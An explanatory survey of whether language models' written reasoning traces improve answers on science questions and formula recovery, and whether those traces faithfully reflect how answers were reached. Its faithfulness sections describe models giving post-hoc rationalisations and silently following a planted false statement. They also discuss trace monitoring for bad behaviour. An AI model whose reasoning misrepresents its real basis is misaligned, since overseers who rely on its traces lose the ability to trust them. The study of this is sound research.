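# Intermediate reasoning in language models on scientific tasks: whether it improves answers and whether it is faithful

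## What are intermediate reasoning, formula recovery and faithfulness?

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. It can answer a question immediately, which is called direct answering, or first write out intermediate steps, such as the columns of a long addition or the rearrangement of an equation. The text of those steps is called the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

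Whether writing out reasoning steps improves a model's answer is a separate question from whether those steps accurately describe how the model reached it. The steps can improve the answer by giving the model somewhere to keep partial results, yet omit what determined the answer. A trace that describes the process accurately may also not improve the answer, because the model would have given the same one without it.

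Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods. In 217 of them, a central claim depended on the trace accurately recording the model's internal computation.

### How a written step becomes an input

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In each cycle the model takes in all the text so far, runs it through a fixed stack of calculations and produces one more token. That token joins the text, and the longer text is the input to the next cycle. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as

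S_(k+1) = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where S_0 is the user's question, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". Nothing else passes from one cycle to the next. (Models do keep a cache of earlier calculations to save time, but it holds nothing that they could not recompute from the text.) If the model needs a partial result fifty tokens later, then either the result is there in the text or the model has to work it out again. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likens this to a person thinking out loud, whose spoken steps feed back into the reasoning.

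Levy and colleagues prefer a different comparison, to a person working on a problem at a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and they can add one word to the board before each reset, so they would write down intermediate results. Someone who later read the board would see those results but none of the mental arithmetic between them, and might misread the person's private abbreviations.

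The same paper illustrates this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The rule computes each number from all the earlier ones, so a program that works through the sequence needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to compute 42. But that list doesn't explain 42, because it doesn't contain the rule. A program could also add 10 to every number it stores and subtract 10 when it reads the number back. It would work just as well, but anyone who took the stored numbers at face value would be wrong about all of them. The argument shows only that a computation can depend on text that doesn't describe it. Experiments are needed to measure how often the traces of real models are misleading.

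### From scratchpads to reasoning models

In 2021 large language models could write short programs but could not reliably add long numbers. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, attributed this at least partly to the fixed amount of computation in a single pass through the model, however hard the problem. They kept the model's design and had it write intermediate steps into a "scratchpad" before the answer. The training text for 29 + 57 works column by column: 9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1; then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, carry 0; so the answer is 86. They taught models this format by supervised fine-tuning, which is further training to reproduce given outputs. After training on sums of up to eight digits, the larger scratchpad models could also do some sums of nine and ten digits. Models trained only on sums and their answers failed completely on these longer sums.

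Soon afterwards Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without training. They placed a few worked examples, typically eight, in the prompt before the new question. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the worked solution is that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then writes out steps for the new question in the same way. When asked about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more, the model wrongly answers 27 if it answers directly, but correctly answers 9 after writing out the steps. At the time the method helped only models with around 100 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers, or weights), while smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps. Elicitation means getting a trace through a prompt or a setting, without changing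 the weights.

Wei and colleagues also listed interpretability among the attractions of their method. They wrote that the trace suggests how the model "might have arrived at a particular answer", but that fully characterising the underlying computation remained an open question.

Developers then trained models to write intermediate steps. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, an early reasoning model trained to write a long trace before answering. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Accuracy rose with more of this training and with more computation spent on each question. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave solutions to mathematics and code problems a score of 1 if they were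 correct and 0 otherwise. Such a rule gives the same score to any trace that leads to a correct answer, whether or not the trace accurately describes the model's computation.

Some leading models no longer offer direct answering. Anthropic keeps "thinking", its name for the trace, always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and offers a reasoning effort setting that controls how deeply the model thinks before it answers. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, a request to switch thinking off in the earlier Claude Fable 5 returns an error. Experimenters who want to know what the trace contributes in these models therefore have to compare higher effort settings with lower ones.

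Readers also see less of the trace than they used to. Anthropic's recent models hide it by default and supply a summary on request, and OpenAI showed o1 users a summary written by a model. OpenAI argued for keeping the raw trace as a way to monitor for bad behaviour, "Assuming it is faithful and legible". A scientist who reads a summary must also assume that it accurately reflects the trace.

### Formula recovery

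Formula recovery, studied in the field of symbolic regression, means finding the equation that generated a set of data. In ordinary regression, an analyst first chooses the form of the equation, such as a straight line, and the computer fits the constants. In symbolic regression, the program has to find the form too, as Sharlin and Josephson (2024) explain in *In Context Learning and Reasoning for Symbolic Regression with Large Language Models*. The task is useful for studying reasoning traces because the experimenter knows the true formula and a reader can check the steps leading to it.

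Take four measurements of x and y: (1, 1), (2, 1.5), (4, 2) and (10, 2.5). The values of y climb quickly and then level off. One way to handle a curve like this is to plot 1/y against 1/x, which turns the four points into (1, 1), (0.5, 0.667), (0.25, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.4). These lie on a straight line with slope 2/3 and intercept 1/3:

1/y = 1/3 + (2/3)(1/x)

Putting the right-hand side over a common denominator gives (x + 2)/(3x), and taking the reciprocal of both sides gives the formula that generated the data, y = 3x/(2 + x). As x grows, y approaches 3.

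The cubic y = (x³ − 19x² + 122x + 40)/144 also passes through all four points exactly, but it has the wrong form. At x = 20 it gives 20, where the true formula gives about 2.7. A formula can also have the right form but fit the data poorly because its constants are wrong. For example, y = 5x/(7 + x) gives 0.63 at x = 1, where the measurement is 1.

Researchers accordingly score the two things separately. For numerical fit a common measure is the normalised mean squared error,

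NMSE = Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ŷ is the formula's prediction, y the measured value and ȳ the average of the measured values. Zero means a perfect fit, and 1 means that the formula does no better than predicting the average every time. Symbolic accuracy is the share of problems on which the proposed formula has the same form as the true one, whatever the values of its constants. Judging "the same form" takes some care, since one formula can appear in many guises. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, gave the job to the language model GPT-4o, which compared the formulas after the removal of their constants, and its verdicts agreed with those of human judges in 94.6% of 130 sampled cases.

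Testing the fit on data from outside the original range exposes many wrong formulas that fit well within it. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) fitted a polynomial to the first 35 minutes of an object's cooling. The polynomial matched those minutes closely but then predicted that the object would become colder than the room. The paper also points out that at large x, with slightly noisy data, no test can distinguish x² from x² + log x, although the extra term may be the scientifically interesting part. In practice, the gap between scores for fit and for symbolic match is wide. *SymbolicArena* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods, and the best-fitting one scored 78 out of 100 for fit within the original range and 42 for symbolic match.

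### Two models, one derivation

Suppose two language models receive the four measurements, and both write the derivation above, word for word, followed by y = 3x/(2 + x). The first model had no formula until the reciprocals fell on a line, and it took the constants from the slope and intercept in its own text. The second model matched the levelling-off curve to Langmuir's law of adsorption, q = c₁p/(c₂ + p), a textbook formula for the amount of gas that sticks to a surface at pressure p. It calculated the constants internally from two of the points, then added a derivation of the kind that usually accompanies such answers. Its trace is a post-hoc rationalisation, which justifies an answer that the model had already reached in another way.

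A model could realistically recognise a known formula instead of working it out from the data. Sharlin and Josephson tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on Langmuir's law, among other cases. They also tried Kepler's law of planetary motion and other famous relations, but moved those results to a supplement because the models often inferred the law from the description of the problem. Even with no description, the models recognised Kepler's law from the planets' orbital periods.

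The two models produce identical text, with the same symbolic accuracy and numerical fit, so an experimenter has to change something to tell them apart. If the experimenter changes the slope in the trace from 2/3 to 1 and lets each model continue from there, the deriving model should answer y = 3x/(3 + x), while the recognising model may well still answer y = 3x/(2 + x).

### Faithfulness and the four properties of a trace

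The deriving model's trace is faithful, unlike the recognising model's. The usual definition of faithfulness comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which predates chain-of-thought prompting and covers explanations of language software in general. A faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

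Plausibility is the easiest property of a trace to mistake for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also reject correct answers as a measure, since a faithful account of a mistake has to include the mistake. By that standard, the sound algebra in the Langmuir example is not evidence for or against the faithfulness of either model's trace.

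Usefulness is also a separate property. A trace is useful if the model answers more accurately with it than without it. An experimenter can measure this by counting right answers, without reading the trace. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights words in its input as the supposed grounds for its decision. It highlights random meaningful words when the decision is right and random punctuation when the decision is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights because highlighted punctuation warns them of an error, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided. Similarly, a trace can help the model without showing how it reached its answer, as the whiteboard and the Catalan numbers illustrate.

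An answer causally depends on the written steps if changing the steps would change the answer. Barez and colleagues suggest replacing a step with its logical negation; if the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, call this property necessity and stress that reading transcripts cannot establish it, because it concerns what would have happened if the trace had been different. Barez and colleagues give an example where dependence fails. Someone adds to a question about a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm the false statement that these lengths sum to 32, and the model changes its answer from 30 to 32 without mentioning where the new figure came from, so the written steps were not the real basis for the answer.

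Completeness means that the trace omits nothing that mattered to the answer. The triangle trace fails here as well, since the false statement changed the answer and the trace never mentions it. Jia and colleagues give completeness a mathematical form. With P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer, a trace is complete if

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

that is, if someone who has the trace would learn almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt. This suits cases in which a clue in the prompt slips past the trace. It suits the Langmuir case less well. A derivation that ends in the finished formula tells the reader everything about the answer, so the recognising model would pass, even though its trace never mentions the remembered law. The omission there concerns something the model brought from its training, and only a broader wording, such as the demand of Barez and colleagues that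 a trace disclose all critical causal factors, covers it.

A trace can affect the answer without fully explaining how the model reached it, and the reverse is also possible. A third model might recognise Langmuir's law, choose the reciprocal plot for that reason, and then actually take its constants from the slope and intercept it has written down. Altering the slope would change its answer, so the answer depends on the trace. But the trace omits that the model got the form of the equation, which symbolic accuracy measures, by recognising the law. A fourth model might write that it recognised the law and that the algebra is only a check. Its account would be complete and true, though editing the algebra would not change the answer. Jia and colleagues would mark that trace down for lacking necessity, but it appears faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition.

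Researchers disagree about which omissions from a trace are serious. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) treats a trace as a compressed account that cannot mention every influence, and warns against counting each omission as unfaithfulness. Barez and colleagues also accept that a trace need not report every internal calculation. The recognising model's omission seems serious on any view, because its trace describes a different route from the one the model took.

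Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no explanation of a complex model would be faithful in every case, and argued for measuring degrees of faithfulness for each task and input. The degree can also vary within a single trace. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), most existing tests rate a whole model or a whole response and do not examine what individual steps contribute. Rating the third model's whole response as either faithful or unfaithful would be wrong, because the arithmetic in its trace produced the constants, but the stated reason for the form of the equation did not produce the form.

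## Does reasoning before answering improve answers to science questions?

Some science questions require calculation, some require recalling facts, and many require both. Early evidence suggested that reasoning traces would help mainly with calculation.

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) went through 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering, with 1,218 comparisons in total. Asking models to write out steps raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking a coin through a series of flips), by 12.3 points in mathematics, a category that included physics questions, and by 6.9 points in logic. Across all other categories, the average rose from 56.1 to 56.8. Sprague and colleagues did not count this as a success, because a model that writes steps uses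 more computation, and a fair comparison would let the direct method use as much.

They also tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. The most relevant result for science came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects. They sorted the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the gain from writing steps. On the rest, models were almost equally accurate with or without steps. The equals sign is a rough marker, because a question can land in the first group only because the model's response included a calculation. Still, the result suggests that writing steps should help a model work out the pH of a solution but not recall which enzyme copies DNA. The study covered only prompting, and it came out in the same month that OpenAI released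 o1, its first reasoning model.

### Prompting on PhD-level questions

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a report for the Wharton School, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked eight models each question 25 times under each of several prompts. They told the model to think step by step in one prompt and to answer directly with no explanation in another.

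Five of the eight were non-reasoning models. Step-by-step reasoning generally raised their average accuracy, by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.4 for GPT-4o-mini, though the GPT-4o-mini gain could be due to chance. But the models often became less consistent. Meincke and colleagues also measured the share of questions that each model answered correctly in all 25 trials. This share rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did not change significantly for GPT-4o, but it fell for the other three models, including by 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

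Step-by-step reasoning can make a model more accurate on average but less consistent. Suppose a model answers two questions 25 times each. Answering directly, it gets the first right every time and the second wrong every time, so its average is 50% and it is perfect on one of the two questions. With step-by-step reasoning, it gets the first right 24 times and the second 15 times, so its average rises to 78% but it is perfect on neither. Requests for step-by-step reasoning also took 35% to 600% longer than requests for direct answers, or about 5 to 15 seconds more.

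The other three were reasoning models, and the prompt changed their scores very little. On average, o3-mini gained 2.9 points, o4-mini gained 3.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3, while responses took 20% to 80% longer. These models reason before answering whether or not the prompt asks for steps, so the results show the effect of an extra request but don't show how much the built-in trace helps. Measuring its contribution requires varying the trace itself.

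### Comparing a model with itself

One way to test whether reasoning helps is to compare a reasoning model with a similar model that answers without a long reasoning trace. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with its Scientific Discovery Evaluation, which contains 1,125 questions that specialists tied to 43 research scenarios in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. In one scenario, the model has to work out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum. DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning, beat DeepSeek-V3.1, without it, in all four fields and most scenarios.

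Song and colleagues single out the questions on Lipinski's rule of five, where accuracy rose from 0.65 to 1.00. The rule is a guideline for judging whether a drug could work as a pill by comparing a few properties of the molecule, such as its weight, with fixed limits. Sprague and colleagues would have predicted a gain on this kind of counting and comparing. But there were only 20 of these questions, so the number of right answers rose from 13 to 20.

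R1 and V3.1 share a base model, but DeepSeek trained them differently afterward. The training that taught R1 to write long traces may also have made it better at chemistry when it answers directly. If so, part of the difference between the two models would remain even if R1 wrote no trace.

Varying the reasoning effort within one model is a much cleaner test than comparing two models. The weights, questions and prompt stay the same, so any real difference in scores must come from what the model does at test time. The test is still imperfect because effort can change more than the length of the trace. For example, a model with tools may also run more checks or different experiments at a higher setting.

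When Song and colleagues raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high, accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.60 in chemistry, from 0.58 to 0.60 in physics and from 0.74 to 0.75 in materials science, but fell from 0.70 to 0.69 in biology. They conclude that accuracy "barely improves". That is fair for physics, materials science and biology, but the gain in chemistry is harder to dismiss. If every question counts equally, it amounts to about 19 questions out of 276, compared with about three out of 163 in physics.

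### Effort on exam questions

By 2026 researchers could run the same comparison on many models and over a wider range of settings, often starting with thinking switched off. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on GPQA Diamond, with four attempts at each question. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of six of them. A dash marks a setting that the model lacks or the study did not report.

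| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Highest tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 64.0 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.8 | 78.8 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.7 | – | – | 89.4 | 91.9 |
| Inkling | 67.4 | 65.3 | 81.2 | 84.3 | 87.9 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 84.2 | – | 91.5 | 94.3 |

All eight models scored 8 to 26 points higher at the highest reasoning effort with a reported score than at the lowest. Most of the GPT models' gain came from raising effort from none to low. GPT-5.6-sol gained 8.6 points from that change and only 2.1 more from all the higher settings. Claude Sonnet 5 and Inkling scored slightly lower at low effort than with no thinking, although the 95% intervals overlap.

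Models in the "none" column had thinking off but could still write out a solution, because Sun and colleagues used a standard prompt from OpenAI's simple-evals collection that asks the model to think step by step before it answers. The table therefore mostly shows how much built-in reasoning adds to prompted reasoning, which is a good deal. The Wharton study instead added prompted reasoning to built-in reasoning and found almost no improvement.

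A higher average score can hide losses on individual questions. When Inkling went from low to medium effort, it solved 16 more questions overall but failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low effort. Some reversals like these are bound to happen by chance. When Sun and colleagues repeated runs on a separate programming test, tasks flipped from solved to unsolved about as often as expected by chance. Their results are better evidence that extra effort doesn't guarantee a right answer on a given question than that it makes any question harder.

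Other tests show gains of similar size between low and high effort. *FrontierScience* (2026) introduced expert-written questions in physics, chemistry and biology, including olympiad-style problems with short answers and research problems taken from parts of real research tasks. According to Dataconomy, GPT-5.2 went from 67.5% at low effort to 77.1% at the highest on the olympiad problems, and from 18.2% to 25.2% on the research problems. More effort also helped with a task that requires no equations. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) looked at the references that the model supplied for 1,000 scientific papers. On average, 78.3% of them passed verification at low effort and 84.8% at high effort. The rule that Sprague and colleagues found for prompting in 2024 therefore does not seem to hold for everything that current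 models do with more effort.

### Switching thinking off

Turning off a model's thinking setting often doesn't stop it from reasoning, which complicates experiments that compare answers with thinking on and off. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) switched off the setting in several models and examined what the models wrote before the final answer. In all four models they compared across the subject areas of MMLU, explicit reasoning was most common in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, where between 60% and 86% of responses still contained at least one step of inference. On open-ended mathematics problems, the figure for DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 99.9%.

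Lei and colleagues then tried to force direct answers by starting each response with "The answer is". With thinking simply switched off, four models averaged 78% accuracy on multiple-choice questions and 84% on open-ended ones. With the forced opening, these averages fell to 60% and 33%. Forcing a model to start mid-sentence is unnatural and may itself lower accuracy. Even so, the drop suggests that ordinary comparisons of thinking on and off underestimate how much visible steps help, because models still write out many of the same steps with thinking off.

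A study of mechanics found that thinking can also lower scores. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) gave models written descriptions of mechanical systems, such as a Newton's cradle with four spheres hanging in a row and the first one pulled aside. The models had to turn each description into a working simulation. Software then compared the simulation with an expert's version, including the parts, their connections and the resulting motion. Each model attempted 1,000 tasks. Turning thinking on lowered the success rate from 81.1% to 76.7% in Qwen 3.5 and from 82.1% to 77.9% in Qwen 3.6. It raised the rate from 66.0% to 75.0% in the smaller of two Gemma 4 models and from 81.1% to 86.0% in the larger. Thinking can't be turned off in gpt-oss-20b, but increasing its effort from low to medium raised the rate from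 67.6% to 76.0%.

Thinking reduced some kinds of error. Across the five models, mistakes in mass and inertia fell from an average of about 41 per run to 10, and mistakes in the positions and motion of parts fell from about 42 to 13. But when thinking, Qwen 3.5 produced 21 times as many tokens, and Qwen 3.6 took 40 hours to finish the tasks instead of four.

This comparison is flawed because it changed both thinking and temperature, so the losses in the Qwen models may not come from thinking alone. Gerstmayr and colleagues ran the models without thinking at a temperature of zero, which makes a model always pick its most likely next token, and with thinking at the default temperature, usually around 1, which makes the output more random. They chose these settings because most models did worse at higher temperatures without reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b did better at higher temperatures with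 reasoning.

The Wharton finding that reasoning steps make answers less consistent has not held up well in newer models. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a rule for rearranging symbols. They grouped the tasks into families of four close variants and estimated how often a model would get all four right on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in a row. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased this score from 63.1% to 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and raising it from low to maximum increased the score from 35.3% to 67.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The chance of at least one right answer in a family was close to 100% at any effort level, so more effort made the models more reliable at tasks they could already do.

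The split by type of task matches the older results on prompting, although these tasks were not science questions. Higher effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks. The effect of effort also varied widely between models. Low effort reduced GPT-6 Astra's score by 2.5 points and that of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by at least 18.

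### Longer research tasks

Exam questions have short answers, and the strongest models already get over 90% of GPQA Diamond right. Reasoning has more room to make a difference in tasks where a model must plan and interpret measurements. In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) built such a task around the standard laboratory problem of measuring how well a material conducts and stores heat.

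The model receives the results of one heating experiment on an unknown sample and can design up to four more. It also receives a simulator, which it fits to the data to estimate the sample's properties. For each property, it must report a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value. In 38 of the tasks, the simulator leaves out some real physics, such as a glued joint in the sample. The fit can then look almost perfect while the estimated conductivity is 12% too low. The table shows how often the reported ranges contained the true value in these 38 tasks, and how much the models wrote.

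| Model and setting | Ranges containing the truth | Median tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, default | 62% | 3,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 76% | 5,100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 97% | 47,200 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 94% | 3,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 100% | 19,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, low | 80% | 2,800 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, default | 99% | 20,800 |
| Gemma 4 31B, thinking off | 22% | 800 |
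| Gemma 4 31B, thinking on | 21% | 8,200 |

A model could score well here by reporting very wide ranges, so Weston and colleagues also used a score that penalises both wide ranges and misses. On that score, Opus 5.5 did 28 times better at extra high effort than at its default, and 23 times better at maximum effort. Before running the test, the researchers had registered their main prediction, that Opus would improve at maximum effort. Opus named the missing physics in 35% of its attempts at the default setting and in 92% at extra high effort.

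Most of this improvement came between the high and extra high settings, where the amount of writing grew ninefold. An experimenter who stopped at high would have seen a much smaller gain and might have concluded that returns were diminishing, as Song and colleagues did with GPT-5. But a long trace does not guarantee good answers. Qwen3.8 wrote about 70,000 tokens per attempt at its default setting, and its ranges contained the true value only 38% of the time. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no detectable improvement on the combined score when given a large thinking budget. Fable 5.2 did slightly worse at its maximum setting than at its default, although 60 of its 66 attempts at maximum hit the experiment's text limit.

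*CaveBench* (2026), which asks questions about physical systems using images, found that more reasoning effort helped one model and hurt another. Going from low to high effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. The effect on Sol also varied by apparatus. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on a test in which stress appears as patterns of light. Each apparatus had only ten cases, so that fall represents two fewer correct answers.

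In *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score over twelve tasks rose from 0.272 at low reasoning effort to 0.484 at medium, and was the same at high. The median task still improved at high effort, but a few scores fell sharply, including one that went from 0.327 to zero in all three runs. Some high-effort runs hit a limit before they finished, which may account for part of these drops. *EarthVerse* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on problems about natural hazards and other earth systems, using four different ways of answering. The model's answer score rose from 48.9 with no reasoning to 57.0 at low effort in one of them, but fell from 13.3 at low effort to 8.8 at high effort in another.

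Many of these comparisons rest on few runs, and the runs can vary widely. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 carry out a particle-physics analysis and scored it against an expert's. At low effort, none of three sessions got above 11% of the expert's result. The averages at medium, high and maximum effort were 36%, 49% and 38%, but the three sessions at medium effort alone ranged from 8% to 89%. The experiment can therefore show that low effort was too little, but it cannot rank the other three settings. Sessions at maximum effort cost $69 on average, about twice the $34 at medium.

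## Does reasoning improve the recovery of formulas from data?

Reasoning models recover many more formulas than models that answer without a long trace, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the trace. The models differ in training, and in most studies the language model is one part of a larger system. Other software fits the constants, scores the formulas and chooses which ones to show the model next. The prompt may also describe the experiment that produced the data.

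### The propose-and-fit loop

Researchers usually leave the constants to an outside program because language models have often got them wrong. In an early trial, Sharlin and Josephson gave GPT-3.5 measurements of how much nitrogen sticks to mica at different pressures and asked it to find an equation and show all its steps. The model wrote the correct textbook formulas for the slope and intercept of a straight line and listed the sums that go into them. It then gave the slope as 7.98, although the sums it listed give 5.46. At a pressure of 34, its line predicts about 297, but the measured value was 33. GPT-4 wrote working code for the fit but reported different constants from those the code produces.

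Sharlin and Josephson therefore had the model choose only the form of the equation. One round of their loop works like this:

1. The prompt gives the model the measurements and, optionally, a sentence of scientific context, such as that the data describe nitrogen adsorbing onto mica.
2. The model analyses the data in a scratchpad and then proposes three formulas with placeholders for the constants, such as c₁x/(c₂ + x).
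3. An optimiser searches for the constants that make each formula fit best.
4. The program calculates each formula's error and its complexity, which depends on how many operators it contains.
5. The best formulas and their scores go into the next prompt, which asks the model for better ones.

The four measurements from the first section, (1, 1), (2, 1.5), (4, 2) and (10, 2.5), show how a search might go. Suppose the model first proposes a straight line and a logarithm. The optimiser returns y = 1.12 + 0.15x, with a normalised error of 0.14, and y = 1.03 + 0.65 ln x, with an error of 0.005. The logarithm fits well, but it rises without limit, while the data seem to level off. If the model writes this in its trace, it may next propose c₁x/(c₂ + x), which the optimiser will fit with zero error at c₁ = 3 and c₂ = 2. A model that wrote no trace might reach the same formula by trying many more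 forms.

Every round starts with a fresh prompt, and only the formulas and their scores carry over from earlier rounds. Scratchpad reasoning can therefore improve the proposals in its own round, but any idea that isn't expressed in a formula is lost. In some runs, GPT-4o also found the correct law and later dropped it, because newer formulas with slightly lower errors had displaced it from the list that the program sent back.

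### Removing one part at a time

Sharlin and Josephson tested what each part of the prompt contributed to finding Langmuir's law in the mica data. They ran GPT-4 and GPT-4o with the full prompt, then without the scratchpad, without the scientific context and without the data. Each version had five runs, and after every round they counted how many had found the law.

Both models did better with the scratchpad. When Sharlin and Josephson first added it, the proposals improved immediately and began to include division, which Langmuir's law needs. This is fairly direct evidence that the scratchpad helps, since the model, data and optimiser stayed the same. But Sharlin and Josephson had developed the scratchpad prompt on the same mica data, so the test may overstate how much it would help with a new problem.

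Scientific context also helped. Without it, the models had trouble finding the law in the early rounds. With context but no data, they were more likely to find it early. In one such run, GPT-4o wrote in its scratchpad that adsorption sometimes follows Langmuir's or Freundlich's model, then proposed Langmuir's formula in the first round. This complicates the result, because GPT-4o had no measurements and must have got the form from the description and its training. The models did not always propose the right law this way, because several other adsorption formulas fit the same description.

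Five runs per version are too few to rank the parts. If two equally good versions found the law five times in total across their ten runs, the successes would split 4–1 or 5–0 by chance about one time in five. A 5–0 split would be much stronger evidence of a difference, since it would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. An experiment of this size can show that a part is close to indispensable, but it can easily miss a moderate benefit or suggest one that doesn't exist.

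A trace can also contain plain mistakes. Sharlin and Josephson quote a scratchpad in which the model first wrote that the amount of adsorbed gas decreases as pressure increases, and suggested starting with an inverse relationship. The amount actually increases with pressure. The measurements were listed from the highest pressure to the lowest, so both columns decreased down the list.

A harder dataset, on isobutane adsorbing onto a porous mineral, follows a sum of two Langmuir terms. This true form has a mean squared error of 0.0008, but a much simpler formula, a single Langmuir term plus a constant, has an error of only 0.0012. The simpler formula is physically wrong because it predicts adsorbed gas (or a negative amount of it) at zero pressure. GPT-4o followed such physical rules more often when the prompt stated them in plain English. The biggest improvement was on the rule that the curve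 must pass through the origin.

Sharlin and Josephson also tried a problem with no accepted answer, the friction of water flowing through rough pipes. GPT-4o's best formula had an average error of 0.0092. The Bayesian machine scientist, a conventional program that samples formulas at random and keeps the more probable ones, had found one with an error of 0.0039. The program took more than 18,000 steps, while five runs of the language model produced only 765 formulas. Sharlin and Josephson judged the model's early suggestions to be much better than the program's, so the model made better use of each attempt. The program still found the more accurate formula because each attempt took so little compute that it could make many more of them.

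### Altered laws of physics

Langmuir's law is in textbooks, so a model can recall it. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) changes the operators and exponents in 12 laws of physics so that recalling the originals does not help. At the easy level, Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², becomes F = G′m₁m₂/r^1.5. The medium level also squares the masses, giving G′(m₁m₂)²/r^1.5, and the hard level replaces their product with a sum, giving G′(m₁ + m₂)²/r^1.5. The benchmark has 108 altered laws, each in three settings, for a total of 324 tasks.

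The model designs its own experiments rather than receiving a table of data, with up to ten rounds and up to 20 measurements in each. In the simplest setting, it chooses the masses and the distance, and the simulator returns the force. In the other two settings, it has to work backwards from an indirect measurement. In one task about the speed of sound, it chooses the properties of a gas and the distance d to a wall, and the simulator returns the time t that an echo takes. The prompt explains how the echo works, so the model can calculate the speed as v = 2d/t and then look for the law that connects v with the properties of the gas. The model has no outside optimiser, although in half of the experiments it could write and run Python code.

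Zheng and colleagues used a language model to judge symbolic accuracy, and it agreed with human experts in 98.3% of cases. The table shows the average over four runs.

| Model | Accuracy without code tool | Accuracy with code tool | Tokens per task without code tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Non-reasoning* | | | |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.1% | 14.7% | 1,980 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 18.9% | 2,820 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.9% | 13.3% | 1,590 |
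| *Reasoning* | | | |
| QwQ-32B | 28.5% | 31.4% | 14,490 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.9% | 33.7% | 13,910 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4% | 37.4% | 16,460 |
| o4-mini | 47.8% | 45.1% | 11,570 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.6% | 40.9% | 32,110 |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.1% | 48.1% | 9,410 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 63.7% | 21,540 |
| GPT-5 | 75.9% | 73.3% | 19,150 |

Without the code tool, every reasoning model scored at least three times as high as the best non-reasoning model. These differences are far larger than most on science exams. They are plausible because a model has to plan experiments, calculate ratios, try an exponent and check it, and each step uses the results of earlier ones.

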